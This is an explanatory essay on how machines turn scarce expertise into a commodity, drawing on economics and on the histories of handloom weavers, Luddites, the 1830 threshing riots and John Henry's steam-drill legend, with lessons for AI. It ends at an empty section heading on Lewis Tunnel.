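# Machines and skilled work from John Henry to AI: how expertise becomes a commodity

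## What expertise is and how it becomes a commodity

For more than two centuries machines have taken over work that once depended on a small number of trained people, such as weavers, rock drillers, machinists, typesetters, theatre musicians, telephone operators and bookkeepers. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from examples to write, translate, diagnose and program, now does parts of the work of lawyers, doctors and engineers. Economists study how such machines affect jobs and pay, sociologists study who gets to count as an expert, and historians study what happened in particular trades and how workers fought back. All of them rely on a few ideas about why expertise pays and how someone other than the expert can come to own it.

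### Why expertise earns extra pay

A job consists of separate activities called tasks. Skill is the ability to do a task well, gained by training or practice. Most skills earn no extra pay because most people have them. Expertise is skill that earns extra pay because it is needed for valuable work and few people have it.

The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make fast decisions to prevent collisions, with lives at stake. Yet in 2022 the median controller in the US earned $132,250 a year and the median crossing guard $33,380. The gap comes from training, not the importance of the work. A controller needs years of education and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could therefore fill in as crossing guards, but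 the guards could not staff a control tower.

In their lecture slides *Expertise* (2026), Autor and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson say that expertise earns extra pay only if the goal it serves has market value and the expertise is scarce. Either condition can fail. Farriers lost most of their customers when cars replaced horses. People want correct spelling as much as ever, but good spellers can no longer charge for it because software supplies it for almost nothing. Machines mostly eliminate the extra pay in the second way, by ending the scarcity of the expertise while demand for the product holds steady or grows.

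Machines also tend to take over work one task at a time. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that a plumber does much more than fix pipes. Plumbers also diagnose faults, estimate costs, order supplies and explain things to customers. Some of these tasks take years to learn and others almost no time, and in the paper's model the effect on pay depends on which ones the machine takes over. The same task can also count as expert work in one job but not in another. Proofreading, for example, is a core skill for an editorial assistant but a sideline for a professor.

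### Tacit knowledge and codification

Experts can rarely write down everything they know. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what a person can do but cannot fully put into words. Autor's examples include riding a bicycle, telling a joke, and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. Craft work combined tacit knowledge with steps that anyone could list. An eighteenth-century blacksmith filed and polished each part of a musket until it fitted that one musket, so even two muskets of the same design had no interchangeable parts. The order of operations might have fitted on a page, but knowing when to stop filing could not be fully written down, so apprentices spent years beside a master to learn it.

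Codification means turning what a worker knows into written rules, measurements, recordings or data that others can use. For most of the computer age, codifying work for a computer required a programmer to specify every step and exception in advance, so computers could not be used for work whose rules nobody could state. Economists call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

Employers had long been able to reorganise work so that it no longer needed the craftsman's knowledge. Mass production, in Autor's account, broke the artisan's job into simple steps, carried out by a team of workers using machines and overseen by managers. Once a factory can make musket parts that fit any musket, it no longer needs the blacksmith's feel for filing, so nobody has to find out what that feel consisted of.

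Machine learning, the technique behind current AI, opened another way to codify knowledge. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a break clause, the part of a contract that lets a party end it early. People label many such clauses in real contracts, and the software finds the statistical patterns that distinguish them, without anyone writing a definition. An accountant who uses a similar tool to look for suspicious transactions can see which ones it has picked but not why. Autor calls this reversal "Polanyi's revenge". Autor and Thompson explain that computers can now acquire tacit knowledge but in almost all cases cannot put it into words for people. Codifying knowledge as data can therefore let others use it even when they cannot read it.

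Codifying knowledge can also change who controls it. An employer who wanted a worker's tacit knowledge used to have to keep employing the worker. In legal language, the knowledge was inalienable, meaning that its holder could not transfer it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model powerful AI as a technology that codifies such knowledge and so changes where decisions are best made. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, explains that a firm's headquarters then gains access to what local staff know and no longer has to leave the decision with them. This result comes from a theoretical model, and real firms may behave differently.

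### How expertise becomes a product

Expertise becomes a commodity when it is turned into a standard product that people can buy without hiring the expert. Codifying expertise is not enough to make it a commodity, since a surgical textbook codifies a good deal of it and its readers still hire surgeons.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and they have to pass federal exams. One tool puts cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat and guides an uncertified worker through inspection and repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. An airline that bought this system would get its expertise from a software supplier and could hire almost anyone. Another tool analyses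 a mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data and recommends which tests to run, but using it still takes experience and training, so the airline would still need mechanics.

The hard-hat system would also deskill the job. Deskilling is a fall in the skill a job requires or in the skill its workers keep, and one can happen without the other. A mechanic who always accepted the assistant's advice might lose the ability to diagnose a fault even though the job still required it. But commodification often clearly benefits customers. Measuring blood glucose once took extensive expertise, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, and diabetics can now do it cheaply and with almost no effort.

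Expertise was being turned into a commodity long before computers. The sociologist Andrew Abbott observed in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998) that expertise can reside in people, things or organisations. Printed forms have let people do legal work without a lawyer for centuries. Calculating machines have replaced human workers since the late nineteenth century, and published formulas have long let people use the expertise of engineers and statisticians without being able to derive the formulas themselves. A hospital or a large accounting firm holds expertise in its division of labour and its procedures. Some work, such as designing a skyscraper, is too complex for any individual or small partnership.

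Abbott thought that things posed little threat to professions. Experts usually controlled them, as lawyers controlled their own citation system. Things affected only the most routine work, and they could not change or reproduce themselves as experts can. Organisations worried him more, because they covered expert work at every level of difficulty and often belonged to outsiders, such as the new hospital corporations.

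Abbott first gave this argument as a lecture in 1993, and part of it has dated, because expertise in the form of a product no longer stops at routine work. Generative AI, which produces new text and images, can draft documents and give advice. Faulconbridge and colleagues note that lay people can use it to generate legal advice for themselves. Abbott's concern about outside ownership has held up better, since software companies rather than lawyers or doctors own ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

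Occupations can also use the law to keep their expertise scarce. Jurisdiction is an occupation's recognised, often legal, right to do certain work and keep others out. Huising, Elmholdt and Mäkinen (2026), in *Expertise In and Around Organizations*, recall Abbott's view that professions were the main way industrial societies institutionalised expertise. Abbott also describes professions as constantly trying to take over one another's work. American lawyers and accountants fought over who could advise clients on the new income tax until the dispute ended in a draw in the 1920s. Meanwhile, banks' title insurance companies were taking over lawyers' business of guaranteeing property ownership. A profession may keep work for some time after a cheaper alternative exists, because a machine that can do a task does not automatically have permission to do it.

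### What a machine does to the demand for labour

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for labour. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, illustrates them with a shirt company that has to divide design, knitting, accounting and sales between people and machines. Displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people were paid to do, lowers the demand for labour. Higher productivity raises it, because a company that produces more cheaply can sell more and may need more people for the tasks it has not automated. New tasks for people, which did not exist before a technology arrived, also raise it. The internet, for example, probably reduced the need for corporate librarians, but it created jobs for web designers.

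When a machine raises output per worker, a company employs more people only if its sales rise by a larger factor. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year, ten each, and a machine halves the labour that each unit takes, so that each worker now makes 20. If the company still sells 1,000 units, it needs only 50 workers. It needs 75 to make 1,500 units and 100 to make 2,000, so it employs more people than before only if it sells more than 2,000. In symbols, L = Q / a, where L is the number of workers, Q the units sold and a the output per worker.

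Doubling sales is harder than it may sound. Suppose each unit sold for $10, of which $5 went on wages. Halving the labour would save $2.50. Even if the machine cost nothing and the company passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by only a quarter, and that would have to persuade customers to buy twice as much. It might if the old price had kept most of them out of the market, but not if they already had as much of the product as they wanted.

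New tasks change the calculation. If the machine needs 15 mechanics, the company returns to its original 100 employees when it produces 1,700 units, which requires 85 operators. But this calculation doesn't account for pay or for who the workers are. The company could dismiss all of its original workers and hire 100 lower-paid people.

Across the American economy as a whole, according to the NBER summary, new tasks made up for displacement between 1947 and 1987, and total wages per head of population grew by 2.5 per cent a year. Between 1987 and 2017 new tasks fell well short of making up for displacement, productivity grew slowly, and wage growth per head fell to 1.33 per cent a year. In manufacturing alone, displacement cut the demand for labour by about 30 per cent over those thirty years. The post-war balance therefore cannot be assumed to hold in other periods without separate evidence.

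Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that the extra pay in new work lasts longer when the work is linked to technology, probably because it needs scarcer expertise. But that pay seldom goes to the people whose expertise has just lost its value. Factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. A judgement of automation's effects therefore depends heavily on whether one counts jobs or follows incumbents, the people already working in an occupation when the machine arrives.

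### A pattern to test

It is tempting to read the history of mechanised trades as one story that keeps repeating. Put as a claim that evidence could contradict, the story has six steps:

1. A small group has a scarce skill that valuable work needs, and earns extra pay for it.
2. Somebody studies the skill or records it.
3. A machine appears that does the work worse than the expert at first, and later does it more cheaply and better.
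4. Prices fall and output grows.
5. Incumbents lose pay, jobs or standing, while other people find work.
6. Workers resist or bargain, and the episode leaves stories behind.

Any of these steps may fail to happen even when the others do. A factory that redesigns the work may never need to study the skill. A machine can undercut the expert on price while still making a worse product. Output can grow by half, as in the example of the 1,000 units, and still leave a quarter of the workers without jobs. Resistance may begin before the machine has been shown to work. A strong enough union or licensing law can change what happens to prices and to incumbents.

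The cases are also a biased sample. People remember the contests that a machine eventually won, especially when someone fought back. Machines that stayed worse than the expert mostly went out of use and were forgotten, so a list of famous episodes will fit the six steps better than the full record would.

The steps also have no set timing. If new work appears thirty years after the old work disappears, incumbents have still lost and other people have still found work, but most of the incumbents will have retired or died by then.

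## Handloom weavers and the Luddites, 1780–1850

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps. A spinner twists raw cotton into yarn, and a weaver interlaces the yarn on a loom. In the mid-eighteenth century, British workers did both by hand, mostly at home. Machines took over spinning decades before they took over weaving. In between, hand weavers enjoyed a boom, and then their pay collapsed.

### How spinning machines enriched the weavers

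Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, reduced this to 2,000 hours in 1780. Mules with 100 spindles reduced it to 1,000 hours by about 1790, and mules with power assistance to 300 by about 1795.

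Merchants needed many more hand weavers because spinning had been automated and no machine could yet weave the yarn at a competitive cost. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–1813, and the number of handloom weavers in the industry rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings (two pounds) in a four-day week.

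Historians disagree about whether the hand spinners shared in this. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in 1919 that workers stopped rioting against spinning machines after 1779 because the growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work. Many spinners did become weavers. But Ben Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that hand spinning of cotton, wool and flax employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Nearly all of them were women and children. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys.

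Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used surveys of individual places. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work and another 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also matched some of these parishes with places the agricultural writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Women's work was scarce or irregular in only one of them then, but in half of them by 1834.

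The parish replies cannot show how many women were unemployed, or how much of the trouble came from spinning machines rather than from other rural problems, but several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The numbers also count against the Hammonds' view. Hand weaving of cotton never employed more than about 240,000 people, so it could not have taken in most of 700,000 spinners. It was also concentrated in Lancashire, far from the women who had spun wool in Suffolk between harvests. Humphries and Schneider, in *Stranded spinsters*, suggest that historians neglected the spinners partly because they were women and children working at home with simple equipment.

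### Falling pay in a growing trade

The weavers' good years ended soon after 1800. The statistician George Wood estimated in 1910 that a handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust this for the cost of living, using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, and find that real wages more than halved. A rival index gives much the same result for cotton workers. Yet people kept joining the trade, as Wood's estimates show:

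| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Workers in cotton factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Pay therefore fell for about thirty years before the number of weavers did, and the trade took another thirty years to disappear. Someone who started weaving at 15 in 1800 would have been 46 by the time weavers began leaving the trade in large numbers.

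How far weavers' pay fell depends on the starting point. Acemoglu and Johnson put real earnings in 1820 at about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated the weight of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that a week's pay would buy and averaged the four figures. The average fell by nearly two-thirds, from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The weavers who testified were petitioning for help and had a reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found similar reports from observers with no sympathy for the weavers.

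The cause is harder to settle. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, names the power loom as the cause and says that these water- or steam-driven looms spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820. The counts in Acemoglu and Johnson's own paper make the power loom a doubtful cause in the early years. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. In the first decade of the 1800s a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, and by the mid-1820s it was at most seven and a half times as fast. Even at that later speed, the power looms of 1813 could have done the work of only about 18,000 handlooms, at a time when there were 212,000 handloom weavers.

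Much of the damage was done by then or soon after. Average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815, and since factory wages barely moved, nearly all of that fall must have been in weavers' pay. Overcrowding is a better explanation for those years, because weaving cost little to take up and the high pay of the 1790s had drawn in thousands of people. War with France also disrupted trade. In 1808 Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill that blamed the war for their distress and did not mention machines.

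The power loom mattered much more from the 1820s onward. Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833. The average handloom weaver earned only 75 pence a week in 1830, and competition from machines kept pay from recovering and eventually destroyed the trade.

Weavers had few other jobs open to them. Factories were not hiring fast enough before the 1820s to take many of them, and owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers refused factory work even when it paid better, because at home a family could work together and choose its own hours. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that entering a mill meant falling from "a self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant.

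### Were the weavers skilled?

Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers "skilled artisans" but also say that the trade was easily learned. Both descriptions may be fair, since some fine fabrics took long practice, but most of those who crowded into cotton after 1780 wove plain cloth. Their skill was useful, but it was not expertise in the sense of something few people could do. They earned well for twenty years because the supply of yarn had grown faster than the number of weavers. Once enough people had learned to weave, the extra pay disappeared, and machines played little part in this.

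Croppers, also called shearmen, finished woollen cloth by raising its surface fibres and trimming them level with heavy hand shears. A slip could spoil an expensive piece of cloth after everyone else had done their work. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) describes croppers as highly skilled and well organised, with considerable control over entry to the trade. Gig mills, which raised the fibres, and shearing frames, which cut them, threatened to replace their expertise. Croppers are therefore a better early example of machines taking over craft knowledge than the far more famous weavers.

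### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first believed that machinery was good for workers. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in 1817, did not mention that it might harm them. That year the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he was still telling fellow members of Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers.

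In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and wrote there that his opinion on the subject had undergone "a considerable change". In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him, but Acemoglu and Johnson think it was events. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws, the system of relief for the destitute, where he would have heard a great deal about workers who could not live on their wages. That August, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, troops attacked and broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform in Manchester. Many of them were angry handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is plausible but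 circumstantial, and some historians think he just came round late to Barton's argument. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the new chapter as less gloomy than it sounds, since Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving and, eventually, the demand for labour.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain in modern terms how a machine can raise output and still hurt workers. An employer deciding whether to hire looks at what one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Average output per worker can rise while the marginal product falls. Suppose ten hand weavers make ten pieces of cloth each, and an eleventh would make ten more. A factory then produces 200 pieces with two people tending the looms. Average output has risen from 10 pieces to 100, but a third person with no loom to tend might add almost nothing, so the factory has no reason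 to hire one or raise wages.

### The Luddites

Workers in three textile trades who attacked machines between 1811 and 1816 became known as Luddites. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated knitting frames. In 1812 they spread to the croppers of Yorkshire and to the cotton districts of Lancashire, where power looms were among the targets.

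The knitters' main quarrel was with employers who cut pay. According to a letter from Nottingham magistrates in February 1812, transcribed in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a fifth of the knitters in many places had been out of work. Some hosiers, the merchants who gave out work, took advantage of this to pay below the usual rates, and could then undersell their rivals in London. Food was also scarce. Men in disguise went out at night to break the frames of the hosiers who paid less, along with wide frames, which made the work quicker. They seldom stole anything, and when one of them took some cloth at Clifton, it was returned the next day.

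Hobsbawm used this kind of evidence to argue that machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot" rather than an outburst against progress, and pointed out that British workers had been doing it for about a century. Knitters worked in scattered villages and usually rented their frames from employers, so a strike was hard to organise and easy to undermine. Breaking the frames reliably stopped work and cost the owner money. Hobsbawm also argued that the frames in the Midlands were not new machinery. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' letters and songs, goes further in Smithsonian's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, saying that they were "totally fine with machines" as long as properly trained and paid workers ran them and the goods were well made.

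The idea that Luddites broke machines to put pressure on low-paying employers fits Nottinghamshire much better than Yorkshire. Early on 6 March 1812, according to a servant's sworn statement, at least 30 men with blackened or disguised faces forced their way into a cloth finisher's house at Linthwaite, in Yorkshire. They broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up. The croppers, who finished cloth by hand, wanted the machines gone because no wage agreement would have saved their trade once machines could do it. Even in Nottinghamshire, the attackers did not always target low-paying employers. After men broke five frames at Lenton, a poster offered a £200 reward, and the knitters who worked there signed a declaration that they had been earning the full price. Their employer stood to gain from that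 declaration, but the magistrates also admitted that they could find no motive for some attacks.

Machine-breaking sometimes worked for a while. Hobsbawm credits croppers' attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 with delaying mechanisation there. According to petitioners who complained about them in 1816, gig mills and shearing frames were only then spreading in the town of Trowbridge. Small manufacturers who feared larger rivals often sympathised with the machine-breakers, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay the workers achieved on their own.

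### General Ludd and the law

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably mythical leader whom their letters called captain, general or king. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a note of 23 December 1811 that threatens informers with death "by order of King Lud". Binfield observes in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) that many of the letters imitated legal documents. The writers claimed to be enforcing the rules of the trade against employers who had broken them.

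The song *General Ludd's Triumph*, which survives among Home Office papers from 1812, does the same. It says Ludd's anger "is entirely confined to wide frames" and to people who cut the old prices. In the song, the trade votes unanimously to condemn the machines to death, and Ludd is the executioner. It tells listeners to sing about Ludd instead of Robin Hood. It also looks forward to an end to "colting", the hiring of workers who had not served a full apprenticeship, and to "cutting", which meant cutting cheap stockings out of wide pieces of knitted fabric. Knitters thought these stockings ruined the trade's reputation.

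Anyone could sign the name "General Ludd", which made a few local groups look like an army. The historian Katrina Navickas (2005) argues in *The search for 'General Ludd'* that Luddism had no united organisation or clear aims, and was instead a shared story that sustained its participants for more than two years. This need not contradict Hobsbawm, because knitters in one village could bargain deliberately under a name that meant something else in the next county.

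The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight in Spain and Portugal in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame. Anyone who had a rented frame in the house and failed to report an attack on it promptly could go to prison. One member objected that the law might cost men their lives "without at all restraining their offences", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Act covered knitting, lace-making and the mills that spun yarn for them, but did not specifically cover croppers' machines or power looms. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation to a penal colony in 1813, but restored the death penalty in 1817. The authorities executed 17 Luddites in 1813.

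### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

Farm workers carried out the largest wave of machine-breaking. Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks, and before mechanisation it provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In 1830 farmers in Kent began receiving letters signed "Captain Swing". In one, quoted in Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers*, the writer told a farmer near Dover to put away his machine by Monday or "you shall have a SWING", meaning on the gallows. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. A special commission passed 252 death sentences.

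In *Rage against the Machines*, the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified the machines from farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared their locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

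This comparison alone could mislead, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other local problem might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines paid off only for wheat, which British farmers tended to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their politics. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, although they had been no calmer than others before then. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest.

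The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per recorded machine, while a simple comparison with controls gives fewer than 0.4. But the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and advertisements recorded one in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine represents roughly nine real ones, the soil estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

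The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, presumably because labourers near the towns could leave for other work. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

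These riots may have delayed mechanisation for longer than the Luddites did. Hobsbawm judged that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. The 2017 working paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study reported that farmers in the areas that had rioted adopted technology more slowly for decades, though the published article does not repeat this. Threshing was hard work that most labourers could do, so the riots were more about losing a livelihood than losing expertise.

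### What the weavers' history implies for AI

Acemoglu and Johnson draw two lessons for AI. The first is that higher productivity will not raise wages if companies use AI mainly to replace people, unless it comes with new tasks or enough growth elsewhere to create demand for the displaced workers. The second is that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively while employers freely agreed not to hire one another's workers. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that employers could use AI for surveillance, which would weaken workers' bargaining position much as the factory did. They insist that none of this is inevitable, because companies and governments choose which technologies to develop and how to use them.

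One objection is that wages did eventually rise. Historians broadly agree that real wages in Britain grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, and some think the improvement started earlier. The economic historian Gregory Clark's estimates put the rise between 1770 and 1833 at 40 per cent, while Charles Feinstein's put it at 21 per cent. Cheap cloth also benefited everyone who bought clothes. In a Manchester handbill of 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" had already asked, if nearly everyone gains from machinery, "what right have those few to complain?"

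Acemoglu and Johnson accept that living standards eventually improved, but they attribute much of the improvement after 1850 to changes that the power loom did not bring. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, more men gained the vote, and trade unions won the right to negotiate. If this account is right, the later rise in wages does not show that automation alone would have raised them.

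It also came too late for most of the weavers. A man of 30 who earned a pound a week at his loom in 1806 would have been 74 in 1850. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson (1963) set out to rescue such people from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their crafts may have been dying and their hostility to industry backward-looking, but he refused to judge them by how things turned out for later generations. Unlike the weavers, many workers who face AI today have the right to vote and to join a union, so they have a better chance of influencing what happens within their working lives.

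## John Henry and the steam drill, 1870–1914

John Henry is the hero of one of the most widely recorded American folk ballads. In the song, he is a Black railway worker who races a steam-powered rock drill, wins, and dies of the effort. His trade, steel driving, was real, and machines took it over between about 1870 and 1914. Scholars have looked for the man himself since the 1920s and have placed him in West Virginia, Virginia and Alabama, but nobody has found a contemporary record of the race.

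### How steel driving worked

Tunnel builders drilled holes in the rock, packed them with explosives and blasted. Before machines, two workers usually drilled each hole. In *Chasing John Henry in Alabama and Mississippi*, the chemist and ballad researcher John Garst (2002) describes the routine. One worker, the shaker, held a steel rod against the rock, and the other, the driver or hammerman, struck the end of it with a sledgehammer. Between blows the shaker gave the rod a quarter turn and shook off the dust, so that its chisel-shaped tip kept cutting fresh rock. Every so often the pair stopped to scoop debris out of the hole with a tool called a spoon. Singing kept them in time, and when the deepening hole called for a longer rod, a good shaker could change rods without interrupting the driver's rhythm.

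Each blow cut only a fraction of an inch. According to the West Virginia Division of Culture and History, a single blast could take as many as 50 holes. Holes in the heading, the front of the tunnel, were the hardest to drill because the driver had to swing the hammer sideways instead of down.

The work took skill as well as strength. The hammer's head could weigh nine pounds, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rock Drill And Civilization*, and the driver had to hit the rod squarely with the shaker's hands close by. In one version of the ballad, John Henry tells his shaker to pray, because if he misses the steel "tomorrow be your buryin' day". The shaker needed a feel for how the tip was biting. Satterfield's *John Henry* (1984) quotes a West Virginian named Pete Sanders, who had heard that John Henry told his shaker to give the rod "two quick shakes and a twist" to make the dust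 fly out. Blacksmiths resharpened blunt rods on site and hardened them again, and every good smith had a secret recipe for this. They left the hammer end softer than the cutting end so that it would not shatter.

It is unclear how well steel driving paid. Glendora Cummings, whose father drove steel in Alabama, wrote in the 1920s that drivers were the highest-paid Black workers in the South. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson found such stories odd. In W&M News' *Q&A with Nelson* (2006), he says the Black railway workers he had studied were neither highly paid nor highly respected. Both accounts could be true if drivers earned more than other Black workers but still not much.

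### The first machine drills

The earliest machine drills threw a steel rod at the rock. In Jonathan Couch's drill, patented in 1849, the rod passed through a piston. Steam launched the rod, a gripper caught it on the recoil, and the machine turned it before the next stroke. The drill could cut granite blocks but failed commercially. By 1870 many "steam drills" ran on compressed air, with a steam engine driving the compressor.

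American inventors patented 110 rock drills between 1850 and 1875. The first effective one was Charles Burleigh's, according to Chaky's *John Henry v. Charles Burleigh's Drill* (1994). Burleigh improved it after an early model broke down in the Hoosac Tunnel in Massachusetts.

*Mining companies flirt with new drilling technology* (Neese, 2022) describes how copper mines around Lake Superior, in Michigan, began trying the Burleigh drill in 1868. An observer, writing in an 1873 government report, thought the drill could bore more in an hour than three of the best miners could in a day. One mine captain reported that it sped up the sinking of a shaft by 50 per cent. But the drill failed in most of the mines that tried it. It often broke down, and it was heavy and sat on a carriage, while the passages were commonly only four feet wide and six feet high.

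The type of rock mattered too. According to an 1878 tunnelling handbook cited by Satterfield, early drills with a straight cutting edge did badly in the hard red shale of Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia. Engineers later found that a cross-shaped or Z-shaped edge worked better.

These mixed results help explain why experts disagree about whether a person could have won. Nelson says that any two people could have beaten a steam drill in 1871, while Chaky calls the competition "unsporting" almost from the start. A drill running well in suitable rock was much faster than a hand team. But in an all-day contest, the drill's crew would also have spent time moving, setting up and repairing the machine, so a good hand team could have won.

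### The ballad

There are hundreds of versions of "John Henry". Harold Hazelhurst, who learned the song on a Florida railway and recorded it in 1939, said that men came from other lines to work on the track and each might add a verse. In the usual story, John Henry foresees as a small child that a hammer will kill him. When he is grown, his boss brings in a steam drill. John Henry says that "a man ain't nothing but a man" and that he will die with his hammer in his hand before he lets the drill beat him. He drills 14 feet to the machine's nine, lays down his hammer and dies. His wife, often called Polly Ann, mourns him.

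Not every version of the song treats John Henry as a hero. The oldest known text may be a song sheet printed in about 1900 under the name of W. T. Blankenship. One of its verses ends with the line "He hammered his fool self to death" (reproduced in Appalachian History's *John Henry was hammering*, 2017).

In *On the Trail of John Henry*, a chapter of his book on the legend, the sociologist Guy Johnson (1929) gives many other variations. Some people thought John Henry drove spikes into railway sleepers or posts into the ground. In some versions a train killed him, and in others his partner hit him with a hammer, by accident or because of a grudge. A woman in Georgia had heard that he shot a cruel boss, went to prison and died in bed. Johnson's informants also gave John Henry at least six surnames.

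### Big Bend Tunnel, West Virginia

Many versions of the song set the race at Big Bend Tunnel, which the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway (C&O) built near Talcott between 1870 and 1872. Johnson went there in June 1927 to interview people who might have seen it. His best witness was Neal Miller, who had come to the area in 1869 at 17 and carried water and drill steel for the drivers. Miller said that an agent brought a steam drill for a trial and that John Henry beat it, then died of a fever soon afterwards. Neighbours told Johnson that Miller was honest, and his description of the drill matched pictures of early models.

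Miller's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He told Johnson that he had looked in on the race only from time to time. Two years earlier, he had told the folklorist Louis Chappell that other workers said John Henry was later killed in the tunnel. Garst points out that in the interview Chappell published, Miller did not claim to have seen the race.

Garst counted eleven men who worked at or near the tunnel during its construction and who communicated with Johnson, Chappell or both. Seven knew nothing of a contest, and three denied or doubted that one had happened. Six said they had known John Henry, but their descriptions differed. Three remembered a dark-skinned man six feet tall who weighed 200 pounds, while another remembered a lighter-skinned man of five feet eight or less. Sam Wallace, who was about 15 at the time and often at the tunnel, said he had never heard of John Henry until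 the 1920s and was sure there had never been a steam drill there.

The railway's chief engineer, C. W. Johns, also told Johnson that no steam drill had ever worked in the tunnel. But Johns said that fire had destroyed the records from the period, so his denial is hard to check. Satterfield claims that C&O records show a steam drill arriving early in 1872. Nelson, who later found papers belonging to the tunnel contractors, saw no sign of one at Big Bend. Johnson preferred to believe in the race but admitted that he had no documents to prove it, while Chappell was much more certain on much the same evidence.

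### Lewis Tunnel, Virginia

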